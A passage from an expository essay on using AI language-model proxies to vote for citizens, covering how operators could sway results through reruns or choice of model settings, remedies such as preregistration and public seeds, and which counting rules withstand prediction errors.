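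Hiding the vote totals doesn't help if one side's supporters are more diligent, or if opinion polls reveal who is losing. Asking every citizen to check her ballot at the same time and in the same words would reduce the imbalance.

### Running the whole vote again

Now suppose that 10,000 proxies each answer at random with nearly even odds, and that the expected result is 51 to 49 for A. The standard deviation of A's share, a measure of how much it typically varies between runs, is

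√(0.51 × 0.49 / 10,000) ≈ 0.005

or half a percentage point. A is expected to finish one point above 50 per cent, which is two standard deviations, so a single rerun gives B the majority about 2 per cent of the time. Over twenty reruns, the chance that B wins at least once is 37 per cent. An operator who prefers B could run the vote twenty times and publish the run it likes.

With a million proxies, the standard deviation falls to 0.05 points, which puts A's expected share twenty standard deviations above 50 per cent. No practical number of reruns would produce a win for B.

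Real proxies would probably vary less than this, because many would give the same answer nearly every time. If 9,000 of the 10,000 never changed their answer and the other 1,000 were equally likely to choose A or B, B would win fewer than one run in a billion. Rerunning is therefore mainly a danger when the electorate is small or the vote is nearly tied.

Reruns can't expose errors that the proxies share within one specification, because those errors recur in every run. A result can therefore be the same in twenty runs and still be wrong.

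### Changing the specification

A new model or a reworded instruction can move all the proxies together, so its effect does not average out in a large electorate. Suppose that changing the specification shifts A's share with a standard deviation of two points. A's expected share of 51 per cent is then only half a standard deviation above 50, and B has a 31 per cent chance of winning the majority under any one specification. If the shifts are independent, B has an 84 per cent chance of winning at least once in five specifications.

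| What the operator repeats | Standard deviation of A's share | B wins one run | B wins at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same specification, 10,000 proxies | 0.5 points | 2% | 37% in 20 runs |
| Same specification, a million proxies | 0.05 points | almost never | almost never in 20 runs |
| New specification each time | 2 points | 31% | 84% in 5 runs |

An operator would have many more than five specifications to choose from, since three models, four wordings of the instructions, two option orders and three temperatures make 72. Even if A's expected share were 54 per cent, the chance that at least one of 72 independent specifications would elect B would be about 81 per cent. The real chance would be lower, because specifications that use the same model would probably give correlated results. Even so, an operator who could search among them could overturn more than the closest votes.

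The two points are an assumption, and real changes could have smaller or larger effects. Fulay and colleagues found that, with the same biography and proposal, a model's vote could change when they told it to act as a trustee instead of a delegate. An operator would struggle to present that change as a technical detail, because it alters what the proxy is for, but could more easily present a switch to a different model as one. *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (2025) found that, in simulated referendums on transport policy, GPT-4o's votes were more concentrated on a few policies than Claude 3.5's, while the voting method had little effect on the outcome.

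### A replica of a shareholder-vote adviser

Political scientist Andrew Hall saw how much wording can matter when he built an AI imitation of ISS, one of the two dominant firms that advise large investors on shareholder votes. *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It* describes how he wrote ISS's principles into the instructions for Claude Sonnet 4 and gave it 35 real shareholder proposals. With the right instructions, it agreed with ISS on over 90 per cent of them.

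Small changes to the instructions moved the agreement rate noticeably, though Hall doesn't say by how much. One example was whether they emphasised "long-term shareholder value" or "stakeholder accountability". Either phrase would look reasonable in an investor's voting policy. Hall concludes that a bank can't fully escape ideology by replacing human advisers with AI, because some of the ideology moves into the instructions. (Rewording a proposal could also change the replica's vote, which is a separate problem.)

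The figure of 90 per cent may overstate the true rate of agreement. Hall reports no test on proposals beyond the 35, and instructions adjusted to fit one set of cases usually fit new ones less well. The sample is also so small that agreement on 32 of 35 proposals would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 77 to 98 per cent.

### Cummins's 252 configurations

Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, tested such choices systematically. The first study used data from 85 people who had completed two questionnaires. One asked whether people generally get what they deserve, and the other asked about gut feelings towards African-Americans and European-Americans. Language models then answered in the participants' place. Cummins varied four things:

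- the model (nine in all)
- the temperature or, for models that reason before answering, the amount of reasoning
- the demographic information (none, age and gender only, or an extensive description)
- whether the questions came all together, one questionnaire at a time or one by one

This made 252 configurations, and a researcher could have defended most or all of them. Among the real participants, scores on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.26. In the simulated data, the correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78, so a researcher could have reported a strong positive link, no link or a strong negative link.

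The most accurate configuration, GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1, gave a correlation of 0.24. With everything else unchanged, the correlation was 0.17 at temperature 0, 0.00 at 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5. Fixing the temperature at 0 for every model did not remove the variation, since the 31 usable configurations with that setting still covered the whole range from −0.40 to 0.78.

A sample of 85 people is small, so the real correlation is uncertain. When Cummins used half the participants to predict the correlation in the other half, the typical error was 0.24, about the same as the 0.26 for the simulated data. This makes it hard to say how inaccurate the models were. The small sample doesn't explain the differences between configurations, though, because they all simulated the same 85 people.

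The second study repeated part of a 2023 experiment by Argyle and colleagues, using 500 respondents to an American election survey. The models predicted one of a person's answers from the others. Cummins then checked whether the predicted answers were related to the rest in the same way as the real ones. The original experiment's data scored 0.72 on this test, where 1 is a perfect match. Of 66 new configurations, 53 gave usable results, with scores from 0.23 to 0.84.

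A town also could not look up a good configuration in earlier research. GPT-3.5 Turbo with full information and a temperature of 1.5 did best in the second study, but in the first it recovered the link between the questionnaires less well than about three quarters of the configurations.

Both studies measured correlations rather than votes. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) studied whether a researcher concludes that an effect exists, which is closer to a yes/no decision. They had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks from published social science, such as classifying political ideology, and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. By choosing among the models and a handful of rewordings, a researcher could find a false effect for 94.4 per cent of the hypotheses where no effect existed, and reverse 68.3 per cent of the real effects.

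Even an honest researcher making reasonable choices would have reached a false conclusion about 31 per cent of the time with the most capable models. Error rates approached 70 per cent for results near the threshold of statistical significance, which suggests that close votes would be the most vulnerable.

### Removing randomness is not neutral

An operator might set the temperature to zero so that each proxy always gives its most likely answer, but this is also a choice about how to count. Suppose 1,000 proxies each have a 60 per cent chance of answering A. A gets about 600 ballots if each answer is sampled with that probability, but all 1,000 if every proxy gives its most likely answer.

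Other temperatures give different totals. A temperature of T raises each option's probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

| Temperature | Expected ballots for A out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 692 |
| 1 | 600 |
| 2 | 551 |

*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) warns that changing the temperature can make predictions of survey answers less accurate. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) points out that a published temperature also means little without the name of the model, because companies use different scales and the same number may not produce the same randomness.

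Suppose the proxies are well calibrated, so that 600 of the 1,000 citizens want A. The random ballots then give the right total, while the unanimous ones overstate support for A. But the unanimous ballots have higher fidelity. A proxy that always votes for A matches its citizen 60 per cent of the time, while one that draws at random matches her only 52 per cent (0.6² + 0.4²). A designer who chooses settings for the highest fidelity can therefore make the total less accurate.

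The choice between using each proxy's likeliest answer and drawing an answer at random can also change the winner. Suppose 600 proxies each have a 55 per cent chance of answering A, and the other 400 each have a 90 per cent chance of answering B. If every proxy gives its likeliest answer, A wins by 600 to 400. If they draw at random using these probabilities, B wins by about 630 to 370, and most of these citizens want B if the proxies are well calibrated.

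Even at temperature zero, a model may not give the same answer twice, because of rounding differences that Thinking Machines Lab investigates in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. In one of the company's tests, 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different replies, which all matched for the first 102 words or pieces of words, according to msuiche in *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*. So a one-word ballot would probably come out the same each time, but a model that reasons at length before it votes might reach a different answer.

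### What each remedy prevents

| Remedy | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Committing to the specification beforehand | Changing it after seeing the result | The operator tries many in private first |
| Public random seeds | Rerunning in the hope of luckier draws | The specification may be a bad one |
| One run only | Choosing among official runs | Secret runs and invented breakdowns |
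| Publishing all runs | Hiding unwelcome runs | Nobody has fixed which run counts |
| Averaging many samples | Luck in a single draw | Shared errors remain |
| Counting probabilities | Luck, and the loss of minority views | The probabilities may be wrong |
| Requiring agreement across specifications | A result that depends on one arbitrary choice | Many close votes have no winner |

Most of these remedies work best in combination. For example, a public seed does little good if the operator can still change the instructions.

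### Committing to a specification

Psychology had a similar problem with researchers who tried many analyses and reported the one that worked. In 2015, a large project repeated published experiments. Of the original experiments, 97 per cent had found a statistically significant effect, but only 36 per cent of the repeats did. Many researchers now *preregister* their studies by publishing their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before collecting data.

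Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that experiments on AI need preregistration even more, because another attempt takes seconds and costs pennies. Vaccaro tested nine models for anchoring, the tendency for estimates to move towards a number seen beforehand, under 2,430 specifications. The results ranged from reversed anchoring to effects stronger than those usually found in people. Some of this range came from varying the questions and anchors, so it overstates the effect of technical settings alone.

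Vaccaro's template calls for the exact model version, the full text of the instructions, the sampling settings, the limit on retries and the treatment of refused or garbled answers. A proxy vote would also need a fixed option order and a cutoff date for new citizen data. The model's name alone is not enough because, as *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) points out, a cryptographic commitment (a published code that reveals any later change) applies to particular model weights and not to a marketing name.

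According to Vaccaro, Horton and colleagues object that preregistration has little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, since others can rerun it with different settings. Outsiders can't rerun a proxy vote this way, because they don't have the citizens' private data.

A more serious objection is that an operator could try fifty specifications in private and then commit to its favourite. Vaccaro's template requires researchers to disclose their earlier trials in writing. They can lie, but others may later prove the statement false. A town could add a stronger safeguard by adopting a single specification for the year before anyone knows which measures will be on the ballot. It would also need a rule for replacing the model if its developer withdraws it.

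The town still needs a good specification to commit to. Cummins recommends choosing one that matches the answers of some people and then testing it on others. In the first study, the configuration that best matched half of the participants was off by 0.003 in that half but by 0.38 in the other. In the second study, which had about 250 people in each half, the best configuration scored 0.88 in the first half and 0.80 in the second. So a town would probably need test votes from hundreds of citizens, and it should choose the specification using votes on earlier measures, not on the one it is about to decide.

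### Public seeds and single runs

Software usually derives its random draws from a starting number called a *seed*, so the same seed and the same calculations always produce the same draws. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a program for running language models that accepts a seed for each request and gives repeatable answers even above temperature zero. Making the answers repeatable slowed the program by about 34 per cent on average, which seems tolerable for a vote.

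If the operator knows the seed while it is still choosing the specification, it can test specifications until one gives the winner it wants. The operator should therefore commit to the specification and the citizens' data before a public lottery produces the seed. *VeriLLM* (2025) uses this order to check AI outputs, so nobody can predict which calculations the auditors will inspect until all the commitments are public.

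A rule that allows only one run is hard to enforce without a fixed seed, because the operator can run the vote twenty times in secret and present one run as the only one. A rule that all runs must be published has the same weakness. With a fixed seed and repeatable calculations, a secret rerun produces the same ballots, so the operator gains nothing from it. An operator who dislikes the result might still claim that the system broke down, so the rules should require the operator to restart with the same seed and specification.

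Someone also has to check that the operator used the model it promised. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test in which an auditor runs a trusted copy of the model with the same seed and compares the outputs, allowing for small rounding differences. The test detected a heavily compressed version of the model almost perfectly within 300 tokens (words or pieces of words). But the auditor needs a copy of the model, and most companies wouldn't provide one for their best commercial systems. This is a reason to use a model whose weights are public, even if it is slightly less accurate.

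### Averaging samples and counting probabilities

An operator can reduce the randomness in each ballot by asking every proxy many times, but the total then depends on how the operator combines the answers. If each of the 1,000 proxies that lean 60 per cent to A gives five answers and votes with the majority, A gets about 683 ballots. With 101 answers each, A gets about 980. More answers move the count towards the unanimous result at temperature zero. If each proxy instead splits its vote in proportion to its answers, A's expected total is 600 ballots, however many answers each proxy gives.

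Even when each sample ends in a single choice, the samples can be combined in several ways. Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, had a small model answer 12,032 exam questions 128 times each and divided the answers to each question into 16 groups. A simple majority of the groups was right on 40.7 per cent of the questions. A method that gave more weight to groups whose answers agreed, and passed the rest of their weight to groups with similar reasoning, was right on 42.2 per cent. On one philosophy question, it overturned a wrong majority of ten groups to six. Exam questions have correct answers that show which method is better, but an operator can't check a citizen's ballot this way unless the citizen votes herself. So the specification has to include the method of combining samples.

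Splitting each vote according to the model's probabilities removes the randomness of sampling without repeated runs. If the model gives A 60 per cent for Ana, her ballot adds 0.6 votes to A and 0.4 to B. But meaningful probabilities are hard to get. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of extracting an answer, using 32 million simulated responses to American and German political surveys. Reading the model's internal probabilities for the first word of its answer often worked badly. Asking the model to write out a probability for every option gave the best overall match to the opinions of real groups.

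Written probabilities were also more stable when the researchers changed the labels or order of the options. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the largest models scored 0.60 with written probabilities, 0.27 with first-word probabilities, and 0.74 when made to choose a single option. An operator may therefore have to choose between the method that best matches groups and the one that varies least with how the options are labeled and ordered.

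Fractional votes also give citizens unequal influence. A proxy that gives one side a 90 per cent probability adds 0.8 votes to that side's lead, while one that gives it 55 per cent adds only 0.1. People whom the model predicts poorly would count for less. Random draws would have the same effect on average, but fractional votes make it visible.

If the law requires whole votes, ordinary software should use the public seed to draw each ballot from the written probabilities. The model shouldn't make the draw. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) found that language models can describe how a fair coin behaves but produce biased results when asked to simulate flips, and that the bias changes with the wording of the request.

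### Requiring agreement across specifications

Committing to one specification stops the operator from picking the winner, but the winner may still depend on an arbitrary choice. In the earlier example with a two-point standard deviation, A's expected share is 51 per cent, yet B wins 31 per cent of the time under a single specification fixed in good faith.

Vaccaro suggests that researchers can preregister a set of specifications and a rule for combining the results. An operator could do this by averaging A's share over five specifications. If the specifications shift A's share in unrelated ways, averaging lowers the chance that B wins from 31 to 13 per cent.

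A stricter rule declares a winner only if all five specifications agree. B then wins 0.3 per cent of the time and A wins 16 per cent, but the other 84 per cent of votes produce no result. If A's expected share is 54 per cent, all five agree on A 89 per cent of the time. The rule works well for clear majorities but rarely settles close votes, which is reasonable if citizens can decide those themselves.

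If the measure fails whenever the five specifications disagree, supporters have to win under all five and opponents under only one, which gives opponents a reason to get an odd specification onto the list. Sending the measure to the citizens instead removes that advantage. The town should also settle the list before the vote and let both sides propose specifications, each of which has to pass the same test against real votes.

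Even when all five specifications agree, the audit sample of real votes is still necessary, because different models often make the same mistakes.

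## Choosing the ballot and the counting rule

A proxy can fill in a ballot of any length, so a designer no longer has to keep it short enough for a busy person to finish. A town could ask for a full ranking of forty budget projects, a score from 0 to 100 for each project, or a yes or no on several hundred separate measures. These ballots provide more information for the count, but proxies can also make more mistakes when filling them in.

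### The cost of a long ballot

In participatory budgeting, a city lets residents vote on which projects to fund from a fixed sum. Fairstein, Benadè and Gal (2023), in *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World*, recruited just over 1,800 people online to vote on ten or twenty projects for an imaginary city, each using one of six kinds of ballot. Approving a fixed number of favourites took the least time, and ranking projects by value for money took the longest. People also rated approving a fixed number best at capturing their preferences, although a ranking records more about those preferences. People who divided 100 points among the projects were worst at recalling simple facts about the vote they had just cast.

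Proxies spare citizens this work during the vote, but some citizens must still do it during testing. To measure fidelity on a points ballot, the designer needs points ballots filled in by real citizens. If the ballot confuses them, their votes are a poor standard for judging the proxies.

The kind of ballot affects how models vote too. In *LLM Voting*, Yang, Dailisan and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 the same task as 180 students in Zurich, who had voted on how to divide 60,000 Swiss francs among 24 projects. The models' results changed with the voting method and the order of the projects. Describing a student's interests to the model reduced some of these biases.

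A designer can prevent contradictions between formats by asking each proxy for one detailed ballot and deriving the simpler ones from it by a fixed rule. For example, scores determine a ranking (apart from ties), and the ranking determines a list of five favourites.

### Do scores avoid Arrow's theorem?

Adding up scores avoids Arrow's theorem, since it never produces a cycle and the totals for two options depend only on the scores for those two. But as Sen proved, the scores must be comparable between people. Suppose three citizens give these scores:

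| | Bus lane | Library |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 | 10 |
| Ben | 40 | 60 |
| Chloe | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 170 | 130 |

The bus lane wins because Ana's 80-point preference for it outweighs two 20-point preferences for the library. If her proxy had used a narrower range, scoring the bus lane 18 and the library 2, the library would have won 122 to 98. Both sets of scores put the bus lane first, so Ana's choice between the two options can't show which set is right.

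A common remedy is to stretch each person's scores so that their favourite gets 100 and their least liked option gets 0. With two options this amounts to a majority vote, and the library wins by 200 to 100. Suppose the council then adds a park, which Ana scores at 10 and the others at 0. Ana's stretched scores are 100 for the bus lane and 0 for the other two. Ben and Chloe each give the library 100, the bus lane about 67 and the park 0. The bus lane now wins by 233 to 200, although nobody has changed their mind about the bus lane or the library. Stretching the scores avoids comparing how strongly different people feel, but it lets an option that finishes last change the winner, which violates Arrow's independence condition.

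Even if every proxy runs on the same model, scores may not be comparable between citizens, because the model may give more extreme scores to a citizen who writes in strong language than to a neighbour who cares just as much. A designer can check whether some groups get a wider spread of scores than others, but this won't show whether those groups care more. Stretching everyone's scores to the same range is probably easier to defend in a public vote, since it gives every citizen the same range of influence.

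### What rankings leave out

Rankings, on the other hand, contain nothing about how strongly people feel. *Distortion* measures how much welfare a counting rule can lose for this reason:

distortion = max over u of W(best option) / W(chosen option)

Here u is a set of utilities, which measure how much each option is worth to each citizen, and W is an option's total utility across all citizens. The maximum is taken over every set of utilities consistent with the rankings. Researchers often assume that each citizen's utilities add up to 1. A distortion of 1 means that the rule always picks an option with the highest total utility.

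Suppose 51 of 100 citizens slightly prefer A to B, with utilities close to 0.5 for both, while the other 49 care only about B. A wins a majority vote with a total utility of about 25.5, even though B's total is about 74.5, nearly three times as much. Under majority rule with two options, the loser's total can be at most three times the winner's.

Plurality can do far worse when there are many options. Suppose 100 citizens choose among ten options. Option A wins with 11 first places, but its supporters hardly care which option wins, so they value both A and B at only about 0.1. A is worth nothing to anyone else. Option B has ten first places from people who want nothing else and value it at 1. The remaining 79 citizens rank B second and value it almost as much as their favourite, at about 0.5. B's total value is 50.6, which is 46 times A's total of 1.1. The Borda count would normally elect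 B here, so most of this loss comes from ignoring second places, which a ranking records.

These are worst cases, and real preferences may never come close to them. Calculating distortion also means adding up different people's utilities, which requires the same comparison between people that makes scores contentious. Anyone who thinks such comparisons are meaningless has no reason to worry about distortion.

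Scores from proxies reduce the loss only if the proxies can tell a mild preference from a strong one. If every proxy gave its citizen's preferred option 70 and the other 30, the majority's choice would always win. A designer can test whether proxies can do this by asking a sample of citizens how much they care about each measure and checking whether their proxies' scores vary accordingly.

### Equal shares by hand

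Most cities that vote on budgets use *greedy selection*. They go through the projects from the most to the least popular and fund each one that still fits the budget. The *method of equal shares* is a proportional rule with these steps:

1. Divide the budget equally among the voters.
2. Find the projects whose supporters have enough money left between them to pay the full cost.
3. Fund the project that costs each supporter least, and split its cost among them as equally as possible.
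4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no project is affordable.

The version in *Explanation of the Method of Equal Shares* picks the project with the most supporters who can still pay their part, and gives the same results in the example below. Aarau in Switzerland, and Wieliczka and Świecie in Poland, used equal shares in 2023, according to *Proportional Representation for AI*.

A hypothetical town has ten voters and a budget of 10. Three parks would cost 3 each, and a library would cost 4. Six voters want all the parks, and the other four want the library. Greedy selection funds the parks for 9, which leaves too little for the library, so four of the ten voters get nothing.

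Under equal shares, each voter has 1 to spend. Each park supporter pays 0.5 towards each of two parks, and each library supporter pays 1 towards the library. The town gets two parks and a library for exactly 10.

Now suppose that some proxies misread their citizens.

| Ballots | Greedy selection | Equal shares with greedy completion |
|---|---|---|
| Correct: 6 for parks, 4 for the library | three parks | two parks and the library |
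| Two park voters misread: 4 and 6 | two parks and the library | two parks and the library |
| Two library voters misread: 8 and 2 | three parks | three parks |

In the second row, the library now has the most votes, so greedy selection funds it first and can then afford only two parks. Equal shares buys the library and one park, then stops with 3 unspent because the four remaining park supporters have only 1 between them. *Greedy completion* spends the remainder on the most popular project that fits, which is a second park. The misreading changes the result under greedy selection but not under equal shares.

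One example can't establish that equal shares is more robust. In the third row, the proxies misread two library voters instead, and equal shares drops the library while the result of greedy selection stays the same. The second row also shows that stability and fairness are different, because the errors led greedy selection to the outcome that equal shares would have chosen from the correct ballots.

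In practice, the completion step allocates much of the budget. *Completion of the Method of Equal Shares* reports that the basic method spends about 70 per cent of the budget, and *Method of Equal Shares with Bounded Overspending* (2024) gives an average of only 45 per cent for real elections. One common way to complete the method is to raise every voter's share by one unit at a time, rerunning the method from the start after each increase, until the winners would cost more than the budget. This gives the same results as greedy completion in the town's case, but the two can differ, so the town should specify the completion method before the vote.

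The main argument for equal shares is how it treats minorities. *An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam* (Nelissen, 2023) compared it with a greedy rule on 35 of the city's budget votes. Equal shares did better on every measure of fairness in the study, but total satisfaction was slightly lower.

### Fifty thousand simulated voters

The largest test of ballots and counting rules with language models is Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2026), in *Generative AI voting*. It simulated more than 50,000 voters and compared their ballots with those of the real people on whom the researchers had based them. Six language models voted in three settings:

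- the American presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020, using about 17,000 survey respondents
- a survey in Aarau, where 3,314 people chose among five hypothetical projects
- Aarau's actual budget vote of 2023, using 505 voters who had distributed ten points among 33 projects

The 363 elections in the paper are combinations of model, personal information, ballot format and counting rule, applied to the same few votes. *Generative AI Voting*, a 2024 preprint by Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, covered 306 elections and three language models.

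| | Preprint (2024) | Journal (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Individual agreement, US elections | 82.3% | 84.5% |
| Individual agreement, survey with 5 projects | 27.15% | 28.0% |
| Individual agreement, vote on 33 projects | 5.2% | 5.7% |
| Collective agreement, equal shares and Phragmén | 68.8% | 69.9% |
| Lead over greedy selection | 30.7% | 31.6% |
| Lead with equal numbers of winners | 21.4% | 22.8% |

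Phragmén's rule is another proportional method. Voters receive money gradually, and a project's supporters buy it as soon as they can afford it together.

The low figures for budgeting need to be compared with what random guessing would produce. For each pair of projects where the real voter put one above the other, the researchers checked whether the simulated voter did the same. With single-choice ballots, random guessing would match 50 per cent of the time in a two-way election, 20 per cent with five projects and 3 per cent with 33. Approval ballots match by chance more often. If two random ballots each approve five of 33 projects, one matches about 13 per cent of the comparisons in the other, on average. The 5.7 per cent for the actual vote may therefore be no better than guessing.

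Proxies this poor can still largely reproduce the collective result, as long as their errors don't mostly favour the same projects.

Some of the advantage of equal shares comes from the way the researchers measured agreement. Equal shares tends to fund more projects than greedy selection does, and longer lists of winners overlap more by chance. Two random sets of seven winners out of 33 would score about 17 per cent on a pairwise comparison, and two random sets of 16 about 26 per cent. Majumdar and colleagues adjusted for this by counting only the most popular equal-shares winners, as many as greedy selection had funded. The lead fell to 22.8 per cent, and even this may be too generous, because the most popular winners are also the least likely to drop out. (The paper does not specify whether these leads are in percentage points.)

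The researchers attribute this stability to cheap projects, which need very little support under equal shares and so tend to win no matter who votes. Stability isn't always good, because a rule could be perfectly stable by ignoring the ballots and funding the same projects every time.

Leaving people's preferences about types of project out of the personal information given to the models lowered agreement by 18.1 per cent, while leaving out their political interests lowered it by only 3.5 per cent. A proxy for a budget vote should therefore ask its citizen which types of project they prefer, such as playgrounds or bus stops, before it asks about their political interests.

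The models' choices were also inconsistent across ballot formats. For four models, choices matched across formats only 71 to 76 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for people. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because in the actual Aarau vote the researchers derived people's simpler ballots from the points they gave, so those ballots had to match.

The newest of these models, DeepSeek R1, came out in January 2025, and later ones may do better. A conventional neural network that used the same personal information did slightly better than the language models, by 1.7 per cent on individual choices and 2.9 per cent on collective ones. In the preprint its lead was larger, at 3.3 and 4.2 per cent. Like the regression that Ahn and colleagues fitted, the network could learn from other people's answers to the same questions. According to the preprint, some of the ballots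 it predicted were also in its training data.

### Voting for people who stay away

Majumdar and colleagues also tested whether proxies could make up for low turnout. They used survey answers to identify the Aarau voters most likely to abstain because of low political engagement, poor digital skills or distrust of institutions. They removed these people's ballots, then had GPT-3.5 vote on behalf of some of them.

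In a group of 252 voters, 126 counted as politically disengaged. Under the method of equal shares, using proxies for 94 of them recovered up to 50 per cent more of the lost agreement than doing the same for randomly chosen voters. The proportional rules recovered about 7.5 per cent more than greedy selection, or 6.7 per cent more when the number of winners was the same.

These gains are small when counted in projects. Averaged across the three types of abstainer, the advantage over random voters was 0.71 projects under equal shares and 0.47 under greedy selection. Equal shares also kept 84 per cent of its winners when 80 per cent of voters stayed away and nobody replaced them, so proxies had little to correct. A town worried about low turnout may gain more from switching to equal shares than from adding proxies.

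The researchers' argument concerns people who want to take part but face some obstacle. They do not recommend using AI to replace people who choose not to vote, but a survey can't always tell the two groups apart.

### Which budget rule withstands errors?

Other research on robustness seems to conflict. Fairstein and colleagues found that the method of equal shares funded almost the same projects whichever ballot format people used, and that counting only a random quarter to a half of the voters rarely changed the winners. Greedy selection was much more sensitive to the ballot format and to counting only some of the voters.

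But Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of Participatory Budgeting Outcomes*, reached the opposite conclusion. They randomly added and removed approvals in real budget votes and measured how much of this noise it took to change the outcome at least half the time. On average, the greedy rules withstood more noise than equal shares or Phragmén's rule. Some votes were extremely fragile, such as a 2019 vote in the Wrzeciono Młociny district, where changing 0.24 per cent of approvals altered the result more often than not.

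These findings can both be right because the tests measure different things. Boehmer and colleagues counted any change in the list of winners, while Majumdar and colleagues measured how much of the list stayed the same. Suppose greedy selection funds five projects, each with a 5 per cent chance of dropping out, and equal shares funds 15, each with a 3 per cent chance. If projects drop out independently, the greedy list changes 23 per cent of the time and the equal-shares list 37 per cent, even though each equal-shares winner is less likely to drop out.

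The errors in these studies also differ in kind from a proxy's. Fairstein and colleagues left out whole ballots, but a proxy that misjudges its citizen's preferences submits a false one. The random noise that Boehmer and colleagues used is closer to this, but it did not favour particular projects, whereas an error shared across proxies would.

Boehmer and colleagues recommend testing the robustness of the result after every budget vote. In a proxy vote, the operator could alter the ballots a thousand times at the error rates found in the audit sample, recounting them each time. The operator would then ask the citizens to decide on any project that wins in some recounts and loses in others. Such a project may be effectively tied with a rival, so the town could instead fund both if it can find the money.

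### Why Borda tolerates bad predictions

When the town needs a single winner from a long list, the designer must choose a rule for counting rankings. *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019) examines which rules would give the same result from predicted rankings as from true ones. *Virtual democracy* means learning a model of each person's preferences, predicting how they would rank the options in a new decision, and counting those predictions as votes.

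The researchers were building such a system for a charity that distributes donated food. Donors, recipients, volunteers and employees each made about 100 choices between pairs of organisations that might receive a donation. The resulting models predicted such choices correctly about 90 per cent of the time and could rank hundreds of organisations for each new donation.

To study prediction errors, Kahng and colleagues used the Mallows model, in which the probability of predicting a particular ranking is

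φᵈ / Z

Here d is the number of pairs that the prediction puts in the wrong order, φ is a noise level between 0 and 1, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With φ at 0.5, each additional wrong pair halves the probability. The prediction then reverses two neighbours in the true ranking one time in three, but almost never reverses options at opposite ends of a long ranking.

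Swapping two neighbouring options in a ranking has little effect on a Borda count, because it moves only one point from one option to the other. Putting the last of ten options first would give it nine extra points. In a head-to-head comparison, the two errors have the same effect, because each moves a whole vote.

Kahng and colleagues use examples like this one in their proof. 100 voters rank ten options. 60 of them put A first and B second, and the other 40 put B first and A last, so the voters prefer A to B by 60 to 40. With φ at 0.5, about 20 of the 60 voters' proxies put B above A, but hardly any of the other 40 proxies put A above B, because their voters rank the two so far apart. The proxies therefore prefer B to A by about 60 to 40. With enough voters, this reversal becomes almost certain.

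The same thing can happen under any rule that follows the head-to-head majorities whenever they form no cycle, including Kemeny, Copeland, ranked pairs and the Schulze method, which Habermolt uses. Kahng and colleagues proved that such rules can fail even when the true margins are large. They also proved that Borda's chance of ranking two options in the wrong order shrinks exponentially as voters are added, provided the options' average scores are far enough apart.

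Their simulations, with 100 voters and 40 options, support this. Borda never reversed the order of two options at noise levels up to 0.3. At higher levels, the reversals were mostly between options with close true scores. The simulations covered only Borda, so they don't show how often the other rules would fail in ordinary elections.

Borda can be robust to prediction errors and still pass over the option that most voters rank first. In the example, 60 of the 100 voters rank A first, but Borda chooses B from both the true rankings and the predictions. With nine points for first place and none for last, the true rankings give B 840 points and A 540. A town that thinks a majority's first choice should always win therefore has a reason to reject Borda.

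The theorem also assumes that each voter's prediction errors are independent of everyone else's. It gives no guarantee against shared errors, so the town still needs an audit sample.

Some separate mathematical work also favours Borda. In *Noise Stability of Ranked Choice Voting*, Heilman (2022) considers fair rules that never elect an option that loses to every other option head to head. Heilman conjectures that, of these rules, Borda is the most likely to keep the same winner when votes are randomly corrupted, but has proved this only for three candidates and votes so corrupted that they are almost unrelated to the originals.

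Borda is also easy to explain. The food charity's system shows how highly each of the four groups ranked a recommended organisation on average. A citizen can understand that more easily than a Schulze calculation.

### Voting on hundreds of separate issues

Ranking every possible outcome soon becomes impractical, even for software, because twenty yes/no measures can pass or fail in 1,048,576 combinations. Voting on each measure separately avoids this problem but ignores preferences that depend on what else passes. Fairstein and colleagues point out that a voter may want exactly one new library and not care which of two sites it occupies. If the sites appear as separate measures and most citizens think this way, the town may get two libraries or none. A designer should combine such measures into one question with four options: the first site, the second, both or neither.

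Even when no measure depends on another, separate majorities can produce a list that most citizens dislike. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described this paradox in 1976. Five citizens vote on three measures:

| | Measure 1 | Measure 2 | Measure 3 | Votes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | no | no | 2 |
| Ben | no | yes | no | 2 |
| Chloe | no | no | yes | 2 |
| Dan | yes | yes | yes | 0 |
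| Eva | yes | yes | yes | 0 |
| Result | passes 3–2 | passes 3–2 | passes 3–2 | |

All three measures pass, yet Ana, Ben and Chloe each lose on two. If the measures matter equally to them, they would vote down the whole package by three to two. The results would be the same if every proxy voted exactly as its citizen would.

Rejecting all three measures isn't clearly better than passing them. Citizens are on the winning side in nine of 15 cases if all three pass, but in only six if all three fail. Majority rule on each measure always produces the most individual wins possible, but it may concentrate them among a few people.

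The paradox can't occur if the winning sides average at least 75 per cent of the vote. It requires more than half the citizens to lose on more than half the measures, which means more than a quarter of all votes must be on losing sides. An operator that holds all the ballots can count how many measures each citizen lost on and publish the distribution without names.

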